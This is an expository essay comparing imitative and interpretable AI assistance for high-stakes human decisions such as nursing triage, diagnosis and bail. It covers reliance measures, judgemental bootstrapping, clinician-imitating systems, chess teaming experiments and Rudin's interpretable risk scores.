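# Interpretable versus imitative AI assistance in high-stakes human decisions

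## Two ways an AI system can help someone decide

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system gives its output to a person, who makes the decision. The practice has spread through medicine, criminal justice, finance and hiring. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) give the usual reason for this arrangement in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*: full automation in such fields raises safety, ethical and legal concerns, while people working without help can be slow and inaccurate.

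AI assistance can take two broad forms. Imitative assistance gives the person what a human expert would have produced, such as a diagnosis, score, ruling or draft. Interpretable assistance shows the person what bears on the decision, in a form they can follow and check. It is evidence-linked guidance if each claim is linked to the observation, record or source that supports it. Researchers and practitioners disagree about which form does more good, and some think a thoroughly tested system need not explain its output at all.

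Take a nurse who has to judge whether an intensive-care patient is about to deteriorate. The nurse has a chart of vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, breathing, oxygen level) for the past several hours, and the patient to look at. The hospital also runs an early-warning system, software that reads the chart continuously. The same software could help in three ways:

1. It displays a percentage, the probability that this patient will need emergency attention, and nothing else.
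2. It displays the percentage beside the chart and highlights the readings that bear on the patient's condition.
3. It highlights the readings and displays no percentage. The nurse works out how worried to be.

The percentage is a verdict, meaning the system's own answer to the question the person has to decide. The first display gives only a verdict, the second gives a verdict with reasons, and the third gives evidence without a verdict. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports a test of all three on nurses and nursing students. It also describes a hypothetical night on which the choice of display could matter. A dashboard tags a surgical patient "low risk" and the nurse moves on. Minutes later the patient's oxygen level plunges. The algorithm had missed a steady rise in heart rate over several hours.

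Showing evidence changes how a system's mistakes affect the person using it, but does not remove them. A bare "low risk" tag gives the nurse no reason to look again. A marked-up chart would at least have shown the heart-rate trace. But software that missed the rise in heart rate would not have highlighted it, and its other highlights could have drawn the nurse's attention away from the trace.

The nurse also has information that the software lacks. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* mentions pallor and small changes in mental state as signs that nurses often recognise. Because models built on the electronic record may miss what nurses can see, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign*, asked nurses to score their worry about each patient on a five-point scale and collected scores for 31,159 patient-shifts. So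 the form of help matters partly because it affects how well a person can combine the software's information with their own.

### What the system matches and what it shows

The designers of such a system make two choices that are easy to confuse. They choose a training target, which is what they train the system to match, and a form of help, which is what they show on the screen.

Lai and colleagues divide training targets into "emulation" and "discovery". In an emulation task, the correct answers come from people. For example, doctors set the standard for an abnormal heart rate, so a system that agrees with them is right by definition. In a discovery task, the correct answers come from biological or social processes outside anyone's judgement. Whether a prostate scan shows cancer depends on the tissue, and whether a released defendant will be rearrested depends on what happens after release.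 Human experts can be badly wrong about both. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) treats the two as ends of a spectrum, which seems right, since many medical labels mix a fact about the body with a convention for describing it.

Either training target can go with either form of help:

| | Verdict | Evidence without a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Human judgements** | A network gives a knee X-ray the severity grade that a radiologist would give it. | Software highlights stretches of a vital-signs chart that resemble those experienced nurses marked as worrying. |
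| **Later outcomes** | A bail tool gives the probability that a defendant will be rearrested within two years, learned from the records of people whom courts released. | Software highlights the readings that most often came before an emergency in earlier patients, and gives no risk figure. |

The table's left-hand column describes familiar kinds of system, and the examples in the right-hand column are invented but realistic. Knee grading shows why the training target should be considered separately. Radiologists commonly grade the severity of osteoarthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, and *An explainable ResNet50-BiLSTM-attention framework with spatial token modeling and imbalance-aware learning* notes that their grades vary from reader to reader, especially between adjacent stages. A developer could train a system to match something other than these grades. *Artificial intelligence and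 machine learning in pain research* describes a network that learned to predict patients' reported pain from knee X-rays. Reported pain is neither an expert's grade nor a later event, so the table's two rows do not cover every possible training target.

The bail tool belongs to the category people most often overlook. It learned from actual outcomes rather than from judges' decisions, but it gives the judge a number without explaining where the number came from. Training on outcomes therefore doesn't make a tool's help interpretable, and a tool trained on human judgements can still show the user evidence.

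Assistance can be both imitative and interpretable, because imitation concerns whose work the system's output resembles, while interpretability concerns what the person can follow and check. For example, a system could offer a radiologist's grade together with the features of the X-ray that support it. The view that tested systems need no explanation applies most naturally to the lower left of the table, where developers can compare verdicts with facts that don't depend on expert opinion.

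An AI system can also use human judgement as an input. Columbia University Irving Medical Center describes an early-warning system called CONCERN that reflects nurses' concerns about their patients. Using nurses' concerns as a clue to deterioration differs from training software to reproduce them, though both draw on the nurses' expertise.

### What makes a decision high-stakes

A decision is high-stakes when an error does serious harm and is hard to undo, and when a named person is accountable for the decision. The nurse's judgement and a judge's bail ruling are both high-stakes by this definition, but sorting email by topic is not.

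People who must answer for a decision need different things from the software. In *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022) consider settings where a human expert makes every final decision. When the software contradicts the expert, reconciling the two opinions takes time and effort, and an expert who finds this too burdensome may ignore good advice or stop using the system. An expert who changes a decision must also be able to justify the change. Wolczynski and colleagues conclude that such systems should give advice selectively and with reasoning the expert can read.

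When an AI system advises a busy professional, its advice may in effect determine the decision. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* gives the example of a junior doctor in an emergency department who examines a patient with chest pain and then consults an AI system, as the department's guideline requires. High workload, complex tasks and limited time all make the doctor more likely to accept the system's advice uncritically, yet the doctor is still accountable for the decision.

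Lai and colleagues warn that findings about reliance on AI in low-risk tasks may not carry over to high-risk ones, and that results from paid online participants may not hold for judges or doctors. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experimental papers on how well people tell good AI advice from bad, and 20 of those still used novices.

### Following advice, and following it well

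Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour. A nurse may distrust the early-warning system and follow it anyway because the ward is short of staff. Raees and Papangelis therefore keep the two apart, and define three patterns of behaviour:

- Over-reliance is accepting the system's advice when it is wrong. The nurse sees "low risk" and leaves a patient who is deteriorating.
- Under-reliance is rejecting the system's advice when it is right. The nurse dismisses a correct warning as one more false alarm.
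- Appropriate reliance is following right advice and overriding wrong advice, case by case.

We can infer little about which pattern is occurring from how often a person follows the system. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows this with arithmetic. Suppose there are three cases, each with two possible answers, and the AI is right in two of them. A person follows the AI in two cases and overrides it in the third. If the person overrides the wrong answer, all three decisions are correct. If the person overrides a right answer and accepts the wrong one, only one decision is correct. The rate of reliance is 66.7% in both scenarios, but accuracy is 100% in the first and 33.3% in the second.

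Researchers usually tell these situations apart by recording the person's own answer before showing the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only the cases in which the two answers differ, because when they agree from the start, it is unclear whether the person relied on the AI. Under this stricter count, over-reliance means that the person was right, saw wrong advice and switched. The count leaves out cases in which the software confirmed a nurse's mistake, even though the patient is no better off in those cases.

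Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, repeats the definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the system without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

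*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one of the classic aviation experiments, in which 80 undergraduates flew simulated flights, half of them with a monitoring aid that prompted them about events. The aid failed to prompt them about 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, although the experimenters had told them that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always accurate. The aided students still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7.

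Anchoring is the tendency of a first answer to pull later judgements of the same question towards it. It doesn't require special faith in machines, since a colleague's guess can have the same effect. A nurse who sees "20%" and then studies the chart carefully may still settle on a figure closer to 20% than the chart alone would have suggested. One precaution is to ask for the nurse's own estimate before showing the percentage. Such estimates are also useful in research. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses the person's prior prediction to calculate how well an ideal combination of the person's and the AI's predictions could have done, and compares actual decisions with that benchmark.

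### The accuracy of the assisted person

A short formula holds most of this together. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *r* the chance that the person ends up right when the AI is right, and *w* the chance that the person ends up right when the AI is wrong. The accuracy of the assisted person is then

A = a·r + (1 − a)·w

Under-reliance lowers *r*, and over-reliance lowers *w*. Suppose a person scores 75% alone and has *r* = 0.92 and *w* = 0.35 with help. If the AI is right 80% of the time, A = 0.80 × 0.92 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.806, a gain of more than five points. If the AI's accuracy falls to 60% and the person's habits stay the same, A = 0.60 × 0.92 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.692, which is worse than the person scores alone.

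With these values of *r* and *w*, the person decides better with the AI's help than alone only if the AI's accuracy is above about 70%. Above about 81%, the AI alone does better than the assisted person, who overrides more right answers than wrong ones. Only between these two thresholds do the person and the AI together do better than either alone, which is called complementarity. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) derive three similar regions from a fuller mathematical model in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, and call them impairment, complementarity and automation.

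A fall like the one from 0.80 to 0.60 can happen without anyone noticing. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how a usually reliable system can be given a case unlike its training data and confidently make a wrong prediction that a busy clinician does not question. It adds that people are least likely to catch errors when they have several tasks at once, when their shift is ending and when the system has generally been reliable, so a good record can lower *w*.

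So *r* and *w* are not fixed traits of a person. Kong and colleagues show that even a better AI can make someone less accurate if much of its evidence overlaps with what the person already knows and the person counts the shared part twice. People can also defer too little. In Kong and colleagues' analysis of 643 people answering multiple-choice questions, AI help raised accuracy by 21 points, but people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight an ideal reasoner would have. One of the two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, would have been more accurate answering alone than the people it helped.

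Researchers can measure both quantities. In *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists’ judgments in glaucoma*, eye specialists and trainees graded glaucoma severity with help from a simulated AI. They were correct 63.9% of the time when the AI was right and 47.9% when it was wrong. Among the trainees, the figures were 66.5% and 41.5%.

A low *w* does not by itself prove over-reliance, because cases the AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked facts without help on items where the AI had low confidence. They were right on 71.3% of the items the AI got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. The second figure is the fair comparison for *w*.

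The weights in the formula also determine how much a new display must raise *w* to make up for any fall in *r*. Suppose a new design raises *w* from 0.35 to 0.55 but makes people warier of the AI in general, so that *r* falls from 0.92 to 0.87. If the AI's accuracy is 0.80, the two changes cancel and A stays the same. If it is 0.60, A rises from 0.692 to 0.742, nearly back to what the person scores alone. However, A counts every error equally. On a ward, a missed emergency usually does far more harm than a needless check, so a hospital might accept a lower A in exchange for fewer missed emergencies.

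Experiments suggest that this trade-off is common. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared several roles for an AI. The "Recommender" role reduced under-reliance but increased over-reliance, and the "Devil's Advocate" role, in which the AI raised challenges, had the opposite effect. Much of the dispute between imitative and interpretable assistance is about whether some form of help can raise *w* without lowering *r*.

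## The case for imitating expert judgement

An assisted person's accuracy depends partly on *a*, the accuracy of the AI's advice. Psychologists who studied clinical diagnosis had found by 1970 that a simple model trained only to reproduce an expert's answers can be more accurate than the expert. Much of the case for imitative assistance depends on this finding.

### How a copy can beat the original

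Suppose a nurse rates 100 vital-signs charts from 0 to 10 according to how worrying they are. A statistician then finds the weighted sum of the readings that best matches the nurse's ratings. This sum is a model of the nurse's judgement. The statistician doesn't need to know what later happened to the patients, yet the model's ratings of new charts may predict deterioration more accurately than the nurse's own ratings would. Psychologists call this method judgemental bootstrapping.

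*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) explains why imitating expert judgement can work. Professionals get bored, tired and distracted, so they judge the same case differently on different days, and this random variation can only lower their accuracy. A formula fitted to their judgements keeps the weight they usually give to each piece of information and drops the variation. It also drops any valid insight that a weighted sum cannot express. The formula does better than the professional if removing the variation improves accuracy more than losing those insights reduces it.

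The lens-model equation makes the comparison exact. It grew out of the psychologist Egon Brunswik's picture of judgement, in which a person perceives an outcome only through a set of cues, such as the readings on a chart:

J = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

J is the correlation between the person's judgements and the outcomes, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The other terms are as follows:

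- G, the knowledge match, is the correlation between the weighted sum that best predicts the person's judgements and the one that best predicts the outcomes. It is high if the nurse gives each reading roughly the importance it deserves.
- Rₑ is the predictability of the outcome, meaning how closely the best weighted sum of the cues tracks what happens to patients.
- Rₛ is the consistency of the judge, meaning how closely a weighted sum of the cues tracks the nurse's ratings.
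- C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the nurse knows something true about the patients that the model misses.

The model of the judge applies the judge's weights with perfect consistency, so its own correlation with the outcomes is simply G·Rₑ.

If G = 0.9, Rₑ = 0.7, Rₛ = 0.8 and C = 0, the nurse's ratings have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504 with the outcomes, and the model of the nurse reaches 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If the nurse also notices pallor and confusion, which the chart does not record, and this raises C to 0.4, the second half of the equation adds 0.4 × 0.714 × 0.6 = 0.171. The nurse's correlation rises to about 0.675, above the model's 0.63. With these values of G, Rₑ and Rₛ, the two correlations are equal when C is about 0.29.

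Goldberg compared clinical psychologists with models built to imitate their judgements, using 29 psychologists' ratings of 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists saw only each patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg checked the ratings against diagnoses that hospitals and clinics had already made. For 86% of the psychologists, the model was more accurate than they were. When the models were built from about 123 profiles and tested on the remaining 738, they beat their psychologists in 79% of comparisons.

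The gain was widespread but small, as the correlations with the actual diagnoses show:

| Source of the rating | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Model of the typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Model of the 29 psychologists' average rating | 0.33 |
| Average rating of the 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Most accurate model of a psychologist | 0.43 |
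| Simple formula based on actual diagnoses | 0.44 |

Later reviews found effects in the same direction in many other tasks. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers. On average, judges' estimates had a correlation of 0.55 with the outcome, compared with 0.64 for models of the judges. The models' figure is somewhat too high because it was calculated from the equation rather than by testing the models on new cases. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covered only realistic tasks in which judges received no feedback, and models again did better overall. In Robyn Dawes's 1971 study of a graduate admissions committee, for example, a model that used four pieces of information beat the committee by 0.06 in correlation over 111 decisions. There were exceptions, such as clinicians who estimated people's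 IQ from Rorschach inkblot results and beat their own models by 0.14 to 0.17.

The two reviews disagree about whether models have a smaller advantage over experts. Karelaia and Hogarth found that they do, whereas Kaufmann and Wittmann found no clear difference between experts and novices. Expertise could matter through its effect on C, which averaged 0.03 for novices and 0.17 for experts in Karelaia and Hogarth's data. If we put the experts' other averages into the equation (G = 0.68, Rₑ = 0.74, Rₛ = 0.83), the model loses its advantage once C passes about 0.23, which is not much above the experts' average. C was also larger when judges had to find the cues themselves (0.13) than when an experimenter supplied them (0.03). Most bootstrapping experiments supply the cues, but a nurse at the bedside has to find them.

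It is also unclear what the model takes from the expert. Dawes (1972) reported in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that weighted sums with random weights also beat real judges, as long as each piece of information counted in the right direction. If so, the expert's exact weights contribute little, and the valuable part of the expert's knowledge is which information to look at and whether a high value is a good or a bad sign. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Dawes later treated a model of a judge as one of several "improper" models, meaning models whose weights are not optimised to predict outcomes. Another improper model used equal weights, and it too outperformed clinical intuition.

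Most of this research compared a person with a model that would replace the person. As an adviser, the model would show a tired nurse the score that the same nurse would usually give. This helps if the nurse is giving a different score by mistake, but does harm if the nurse has noticed something that is not on the chart and defers to the model, which cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Learning from many clinicians

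In Goldberg's study, the average rating of all 29 psychologists was more accurate than the typical model of a single psychologist, and a model of that average was no more accurate than the average itself. Averaging had already removed much of the noise, raising consistency from 0.77 for the typical psychologist to 0.89 for the group. No clinic can ask 29 people about every patient, but a system that has learned from a large group can give a single clinician something close to the group's opinion with little extra time or expense.

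In *Chess Lessons*, Weissman, Ungar and Halpern (2023) proposed building medical advice systems with imitation learning, in which the system learns to predict what clinicians choose. The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trying to maximise a score. Chess programs became superhuman partly because the rules of chess are well defined, so a program can easily learn which strategies win. Many medical decisions have no such signal. Doctors cannot definitively diagnose many syndromes, even experts often disagree, and an uncertain diagnosis makes the right treatment uncertain too. Weissman and colleagues therefore doubt that reinforcement learning suits the patterns in medical records.

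Two of the three proposers have since helped build such a system. In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, Streiffer, Press and colleagues (2026) used records of 707,598 primary-care visits by patients aged 65 or over at Penn Medicine, a US health system. Their network uses a patient's history, test results and symptoms to predict which of 669 diagnoses and 1,000 orders (tests, scans and referrals) a clinician would enter at that visit. Streiffer and colleagues present the output as a descriptive norm, a statement of what peers would do, and not as the truth about the patient. A doctor can disagree with a norm without proving a machine wrong, which may make the advice easier to override.

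The researchers tested the quality of the advice in a blinded comparison. Ten clinicians reviewed 799 visits. For each visit they saw a list of diagnoses and orders from either the system or the clinician who had seen the patient, without knowing which. They marked the items they disagreed with and added any that were missing. The researchers had decided in advance to count the two sources as equivalent if they differed by less than one objection per visit. The diagnoses met that standard, with a difference of about 0.3, but the orders did not, because the system's lists drew about 1.3 more objections per visit than the treating clinicians' lists.

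This is a good result for diagnoses, but it has two limitations. The reviewers judged whether they agreed with a list, and nobody checked the lists against what was wrong with the patients. The system also relied heavily on diagnoses already in the record. Averaged over all diagnoses, the chance that it ranked a visit with a given diagnosis above a visit without it was 0.896, where guessing would give 0.5. This fell to 0.651 when the researchers removed the patient's past diagnoses from the input. Much of the system's success therefore came from predicting that a clinician would repeat an earlier clinician's diagnosis, which is accurate imitation but not where a doctor most needs help.

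Streiffer and colleagues also tested whether imitating only the best clinicians works better than imitating all of them. They used a peer survey to find 25 widely admired diagnosticians and tuned a second version of the system to those clinicians' visits. This version was no better in the blinded comparison and was worse at ranking uncommon diagnoses. The result fits the view that the benefit comes from imitating the group as a whole. However, admired diagnosticians may see unusual patients, so the comparison does not settle how much individual skill matters.

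### Advice that a weaker partner can use

Another argument for human-like AI is that it could raise *r*, the chance that a person ends up right when the AI is right. Good advice does not help someone who cannot carry it through. This is a familiar problem in chess, where players take a move from a powerful engine, reach a position they do not understand and then play it badly.

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with teams of two chess programs, one strong and one weak. The weak partner was a version of Maia, a program trained to predict human moves, that imitates players at about the 20th percentile on the website Lichess. The standard strong partner was Leela, a superhuman open-source engine. In one format, a coin flip before each move decided which partner would play it, and the partners could not consult. In the other, called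 "hand and brain", the strong partner chose the type of piece to move and Maia chose the move.

The researchers built three kinds of strong partner to compete with Leela:

- One added a search of future positions to Maia's own sense of which moves are likely and good.
- Another looked a short way ahead, using models of the other players to work out which choice had the best expected result.
- The third was Leela with further training on games played in these mixed teams.

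Teams led by each of the three beat teams led by Leela. The best scores were about 66% in the coin-flip format and 60% in hand and brain, counting a draw as half a win. Yet all three were much weaker than Leela at ordinary chess, scoring at most about 14% against it.

The look-ahead engine's coin-flip games show how this happened. Its own moves were slightly worse than Leela's, losing 1.37 percentage points of winning chance on average compared with Leela's 1.16. But its weak partner, Maia, lost only 3.37 points per move, while Leela's weak partner lost 4.21, which more than made up for the engine's own weaker moves. Part of the gap came from making play harder for the opposing Maia, a tactic with no counterpart in a hospital.

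These experiments separate compatibility with people from copying them. When the researchers used Maia itself as the strong partner, which would copy human play most closely, the gain did not appear. The look-ahead engine used its model of a human-like player to predict its partner's next move, then chose a move that a human might never have considered. The clinical equivalent would be a treatment plan that the night staff can carry out correctly, whether or not a doctor would have thought of it. The experiments therefore support giving an AI system a good model of the person it helps much more than they support having it give that person the answer a human would have given.

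Briefly's *The hidden costs of 'helpful' AI*, a digest of a comment that *Nature* published on 31 March 2026, concludes from the chess result that designers should check whether people can act productively on an AI's output, not whether they understand it. Hamade and colleagues likewise call a strong program's move interpretable if a weaker player can follow it up effectively. This standard doesn't test whether people notice an AI's mistakes, which matters in high-stakes decisions because a doctor can act smoothly on a wrong diagnosis. Leela and its rivals were always far stronger than Maia, so Maia never had to notice that its partner had blundered. Chess is also a limited guide because, as the *Nature* comment notes, its aim stays fixed while health care, law and education keep revising their practices. No human played in the experiments, so they show how a program can support an imitation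 of a weak player, not how it would support a person.

### Staying within what people would do

Some AI safety researchers favour imitation because a system that does only what a person might have done should avoid harmful surprises. If a system instead pursues a goal of its own, it may find a harmful way to reach it that no person would have tried.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) formalizes the imitation of a human demonstrator. Its imitator keeps a large set of possible models of the demonstrator and updates the probability of each as it observes the human's actions. At each step, it takes the few most probable models and assigns each available action the lowest probability that any of them gives to the human choosing it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator hands the decision to the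 human.

Suppose two models of a doctor remain credible. One gives a 70% chance that the doctor prescribes drug A and a 30% chance of drug B, and the other gives 50% for each. The imitator prescribes A 50% of the time and B 30% of the time, and asks the doctor in the remaining 20% of cases. It never prescribes a drug without asking the doctor if either model gives that drug no chance.

As the imitator sees more of the human's choices, the credible models come to agree, so it asks for help less often. In a toy simulation of a travel agency with very demanding clients, it asked about 487 times on average in some 12,000 restaurant recommendations, and no client left. The paper's main theorem concerns events, such as rare disasters, that would be extremely unlikely with the human in charge. It puts an upper limit on the probability of such an event with the imitator in charge, and this limit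 approaches zero as the event becomes less likely under the human.

The limit approaches zero very slowly, though. With the toy simulation's settings, it stays above 1, and so rules nothing out, unless the probability of the event when the human acts has more than a billion billion zeros after the decimal point. The simulated imitator behaved far better than the limit required. The theorem is best read as proof that safe imitation is possible in principle.

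It also depends on several assumptions. The true description of the human must be among the models that the imitator considers. The designers must choose well how many of those models the imitator takes seriously. The human must be available whenever the imitator asks. An action must have the same effect whether the human or the imitator chose it.

The main reply concerns the first of these assumptions. Cohen and colleagues concede that a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person, and suggest only that a close approximation would plausibly be safe too. If every credible model makes the same wrong prediction about the doctor in an unusual situation, the imitator does not ask the doctor, because the models agree, and it does something the doctor would not have done.

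The last assumption is a particular problem for decision support because people may treat a recommendation from software differently from the same recommendation from a colleague. If a junior doctor would question a consultant's suggestion but accept the same suggestion from software, then software that imitates the consultant perfectly can still lead to different events.

This argument also requires a different kind of model from Goldberg's. Cohen and colleagues' imitator is designed to choose each action as often as the human would, so it reproduces the human's inconsistency. Goldberg's models gained accuracy by removing that inconsistency. A designer who wants better advice than the expert's must therefore give up some assurance that the system will act as the expert would.

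### Where the case is strongest

Imitation makes most sense when people can observe the right answer only rarely and unreliably, or not at all. Goldberg recommended modelling the judge only for such situations. Where outcomes are available, a system should usually learn from them. In Goldberg's data, the simple formula based on actual diagnoses reached 0.44, while the model of the typical psychologist reached 0.31. Researchers can confirm that a model beats its judge only where outcomes exist, so they have to assume that the result carries over to decisions where none do. Kaufmann and Wittmann give some reason for caution about that assumption. They found that models had a larger advantage when the standard of accuracy was an objective outcome than when it was someone's opinion or a test score.

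The experts must also be good but noisy. Imitation removes the noise but keeps the expert's policy, so the advice is only as good as that policy. In Goldberg's study, the least accurate psychologist's judgements had a correlation of 0.14 with the diagnoses, and the least accurate model reached only 0.16. An inconsistent expert is not necessarily a good candidate for imitation, since they may depart from a simple formula for good reasons. The best candidates weigh the evidence well, apply their weights inconsistently, and have little information that the system lacks.

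Finally, the experts' mistakes must differ from one person to the next. Averaging many clinicians' judgements cancels errors that point in different directions, but it preserves errors that most of them make. Streiffer and colleagues warn that their system may under-recognise delirium, heart failure and depression in older patients because clinicians do.

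## The case for showing evidence and reasoning

When a system trained on clinicians' past decisions leaves delirium off its list of possible diagnoses for an elderly patient, the doctor cannot tell whether the record shows no signs of it or the system has learned from clinicians who often miss it. Supporters of interpretable assistance want the doctor to be able to tell, but they propose different ways to do this. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants models simple enough for their users to follow the whole calculation. Tim Miller, a computer scientist in Australia, wants software to give evidence for and against the doctor's own hypotheses without recommending one. Other researchers want language models to write guidance that helps the doctor reason towards a diagnosis.

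### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that high-stakes decisions call for inherently interpretable models, which are simple or structured enough that a user can read the actual calculation. A black box model is either too complicated for anyone to follow or secret because a company owns it. Developers often try to make a black box acceptable by adding a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output produced after the fact, usually by a second, simpler model that approximates the first.

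Rudin argues that a simple explanation of a black-box model must be wrong in some cases. If it always matched the black box, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user does not know which ones.

An explanation can also predict a black box's outputs well and still misdescribe how it works. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its scores. The formula gave weight to race, and they concluded that COMPAS scores depend on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, and COMPAS seems to combine its inputs in a way that a simple formula cannot reproduce, so the formula may have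 used race to make up the difference.

This argument works best against explanations that stand in for the whole model. A statement about a single output, such as "this score would have been lower with one fewer arrest", can be completely true without replacing the model. Rudin objects that partial explanations often leave out what matters. One example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output. For a photograph of a husky, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same. Both showed which part of the picture mattered, but not how the network used it.

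Many developers accept black boxes because they assume that a readable model must be less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, particularly for structured data, where each column of a table means something by itself, such as age or number of past arrests. One of the examples is a rule list that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if any of these is true:

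- The defendant is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The defendant has more than three prior offences.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On the Florida data, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. The length of the form is also a problem, because if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

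CORELS finds its rules by minimising the following sum:

(share of training cases the rules get wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

The designer chooses λ, the penalty for complexity. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect that accurate, simple models exist. Many different models usually fit a limited dataset almost equally well, and statisticians call this collection the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read. Rudin presents this as a conjecture, and it is plausible, but it does not guarantee a readable model for any particular problem. Even if one exists, someone still has to find it.

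The stronger evidence comes from practice. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results let the team correct errors in the data and discover false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) deny that there is a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "when one considers the full data science process". They concede that extremely small models almost always lose some accuracy. A developer who limits a model to three rules may therefore lose accuracy that a limit of ten might preserve.

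### Reading a risk score line by line

Some hospitals use an inherently interpretable model called 2HELPS2B in intensive care. Doctors there record the brain's electrical activity with an electroencephalogram (EEG) because some seizures cause no visible convulsions. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) describes how an algorithm built the model from 5,427 recordings made at 41 hospitals. The algorithm chose six of 87 possible inputs and gave each a small whole number of points. The right-hand column below shows the scoring for an invented patient.

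| Finding | Points | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Any repeating EEG pattern faster than two cycles per second | 1 | 0 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 | 0 |
| Certain repeating patterns on one side of the brain, or on both sides independently | 1 | 1 |
| Fast or sharp activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 | 0 |
| A previous seizure | 1 | 1 |
| Brief bursts of rhythmic activity | 2 | 0 |
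| **Total** | | **2** |

The doctor then looks up the chance of a seizure in the next 24 hours:

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | over 95% |

These figures follow the formula risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − score)), so the whole calculation is visible. The patient's risk is 27%. If the doctor finds out that the "previous seizure" was a fainting fit, the score falls to 1 and the risk to 12%. If the doctor doubts the repeating pattern, they can look at the recording again.

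The doctor can also see what the score leaves out. It has no line for medication, so a doctor who knows that the patient has just stopped taking an anti-seizure drug can safely assume that the 27% doesn't reflect the change. Rudin gives a similar example from the courts. COMPAS doesn't include the seriousness of the current charge, and many judges may not know this. A judge who assumes that the score already covers the charge will give the charge too little weight. A judge who could read the model would not make that mistake.

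A readable score can still be inaccurate, so researchers have to test it. In Ustun and Rudin's data, 2HELPS2B scored a patient who later had a seizure higher than one who did not about 82% of the time. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 670 shorter recordings from a hospital in Taiwan. Of the 218 recordings with a score of 1, 12% were followed by a seizure within a day, which matches the table. All five recordings with a score of 4 or more were also followed by one, though five is too few to tell us much about the upper end of the scale.

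### Images and text

The main objection to Rudin's programme is that much medical data does not come in tables. A single pixel or word means almost nothing, so a model that used only five pixels of an X-ray would be simple but useless. Rudin accepts that deep neural networks have a major advantage on images.

Designers can build a readable form of reasoning into a neural network. When bird experts explain an identification, they point to parts of the picture and say what each part looks like. Rudin's group has built networks that work in a similar way. During training, the network picks out typical parts of known species, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. Given a new photograph, it measures how closely parts of the picture resemble these stored examples, then adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species. Because the network makes its choice using these comparisons, nobody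 has to reconstruct its reasoning afterwards. These networks were harder to train than ordinary ones but about as accurate.

This is a good answer to the claim that image models must be black boxes, but it makes the network only partly interpretable. A user can see that the network matched a patch of the photograph to a sparrow's throat, but not why it counted the two as similar, because the network also learned its measure of similarity. Rudin and colleagues distinguish fully from partially interpretable models, and prefer fully interpretable ones where they are possible.

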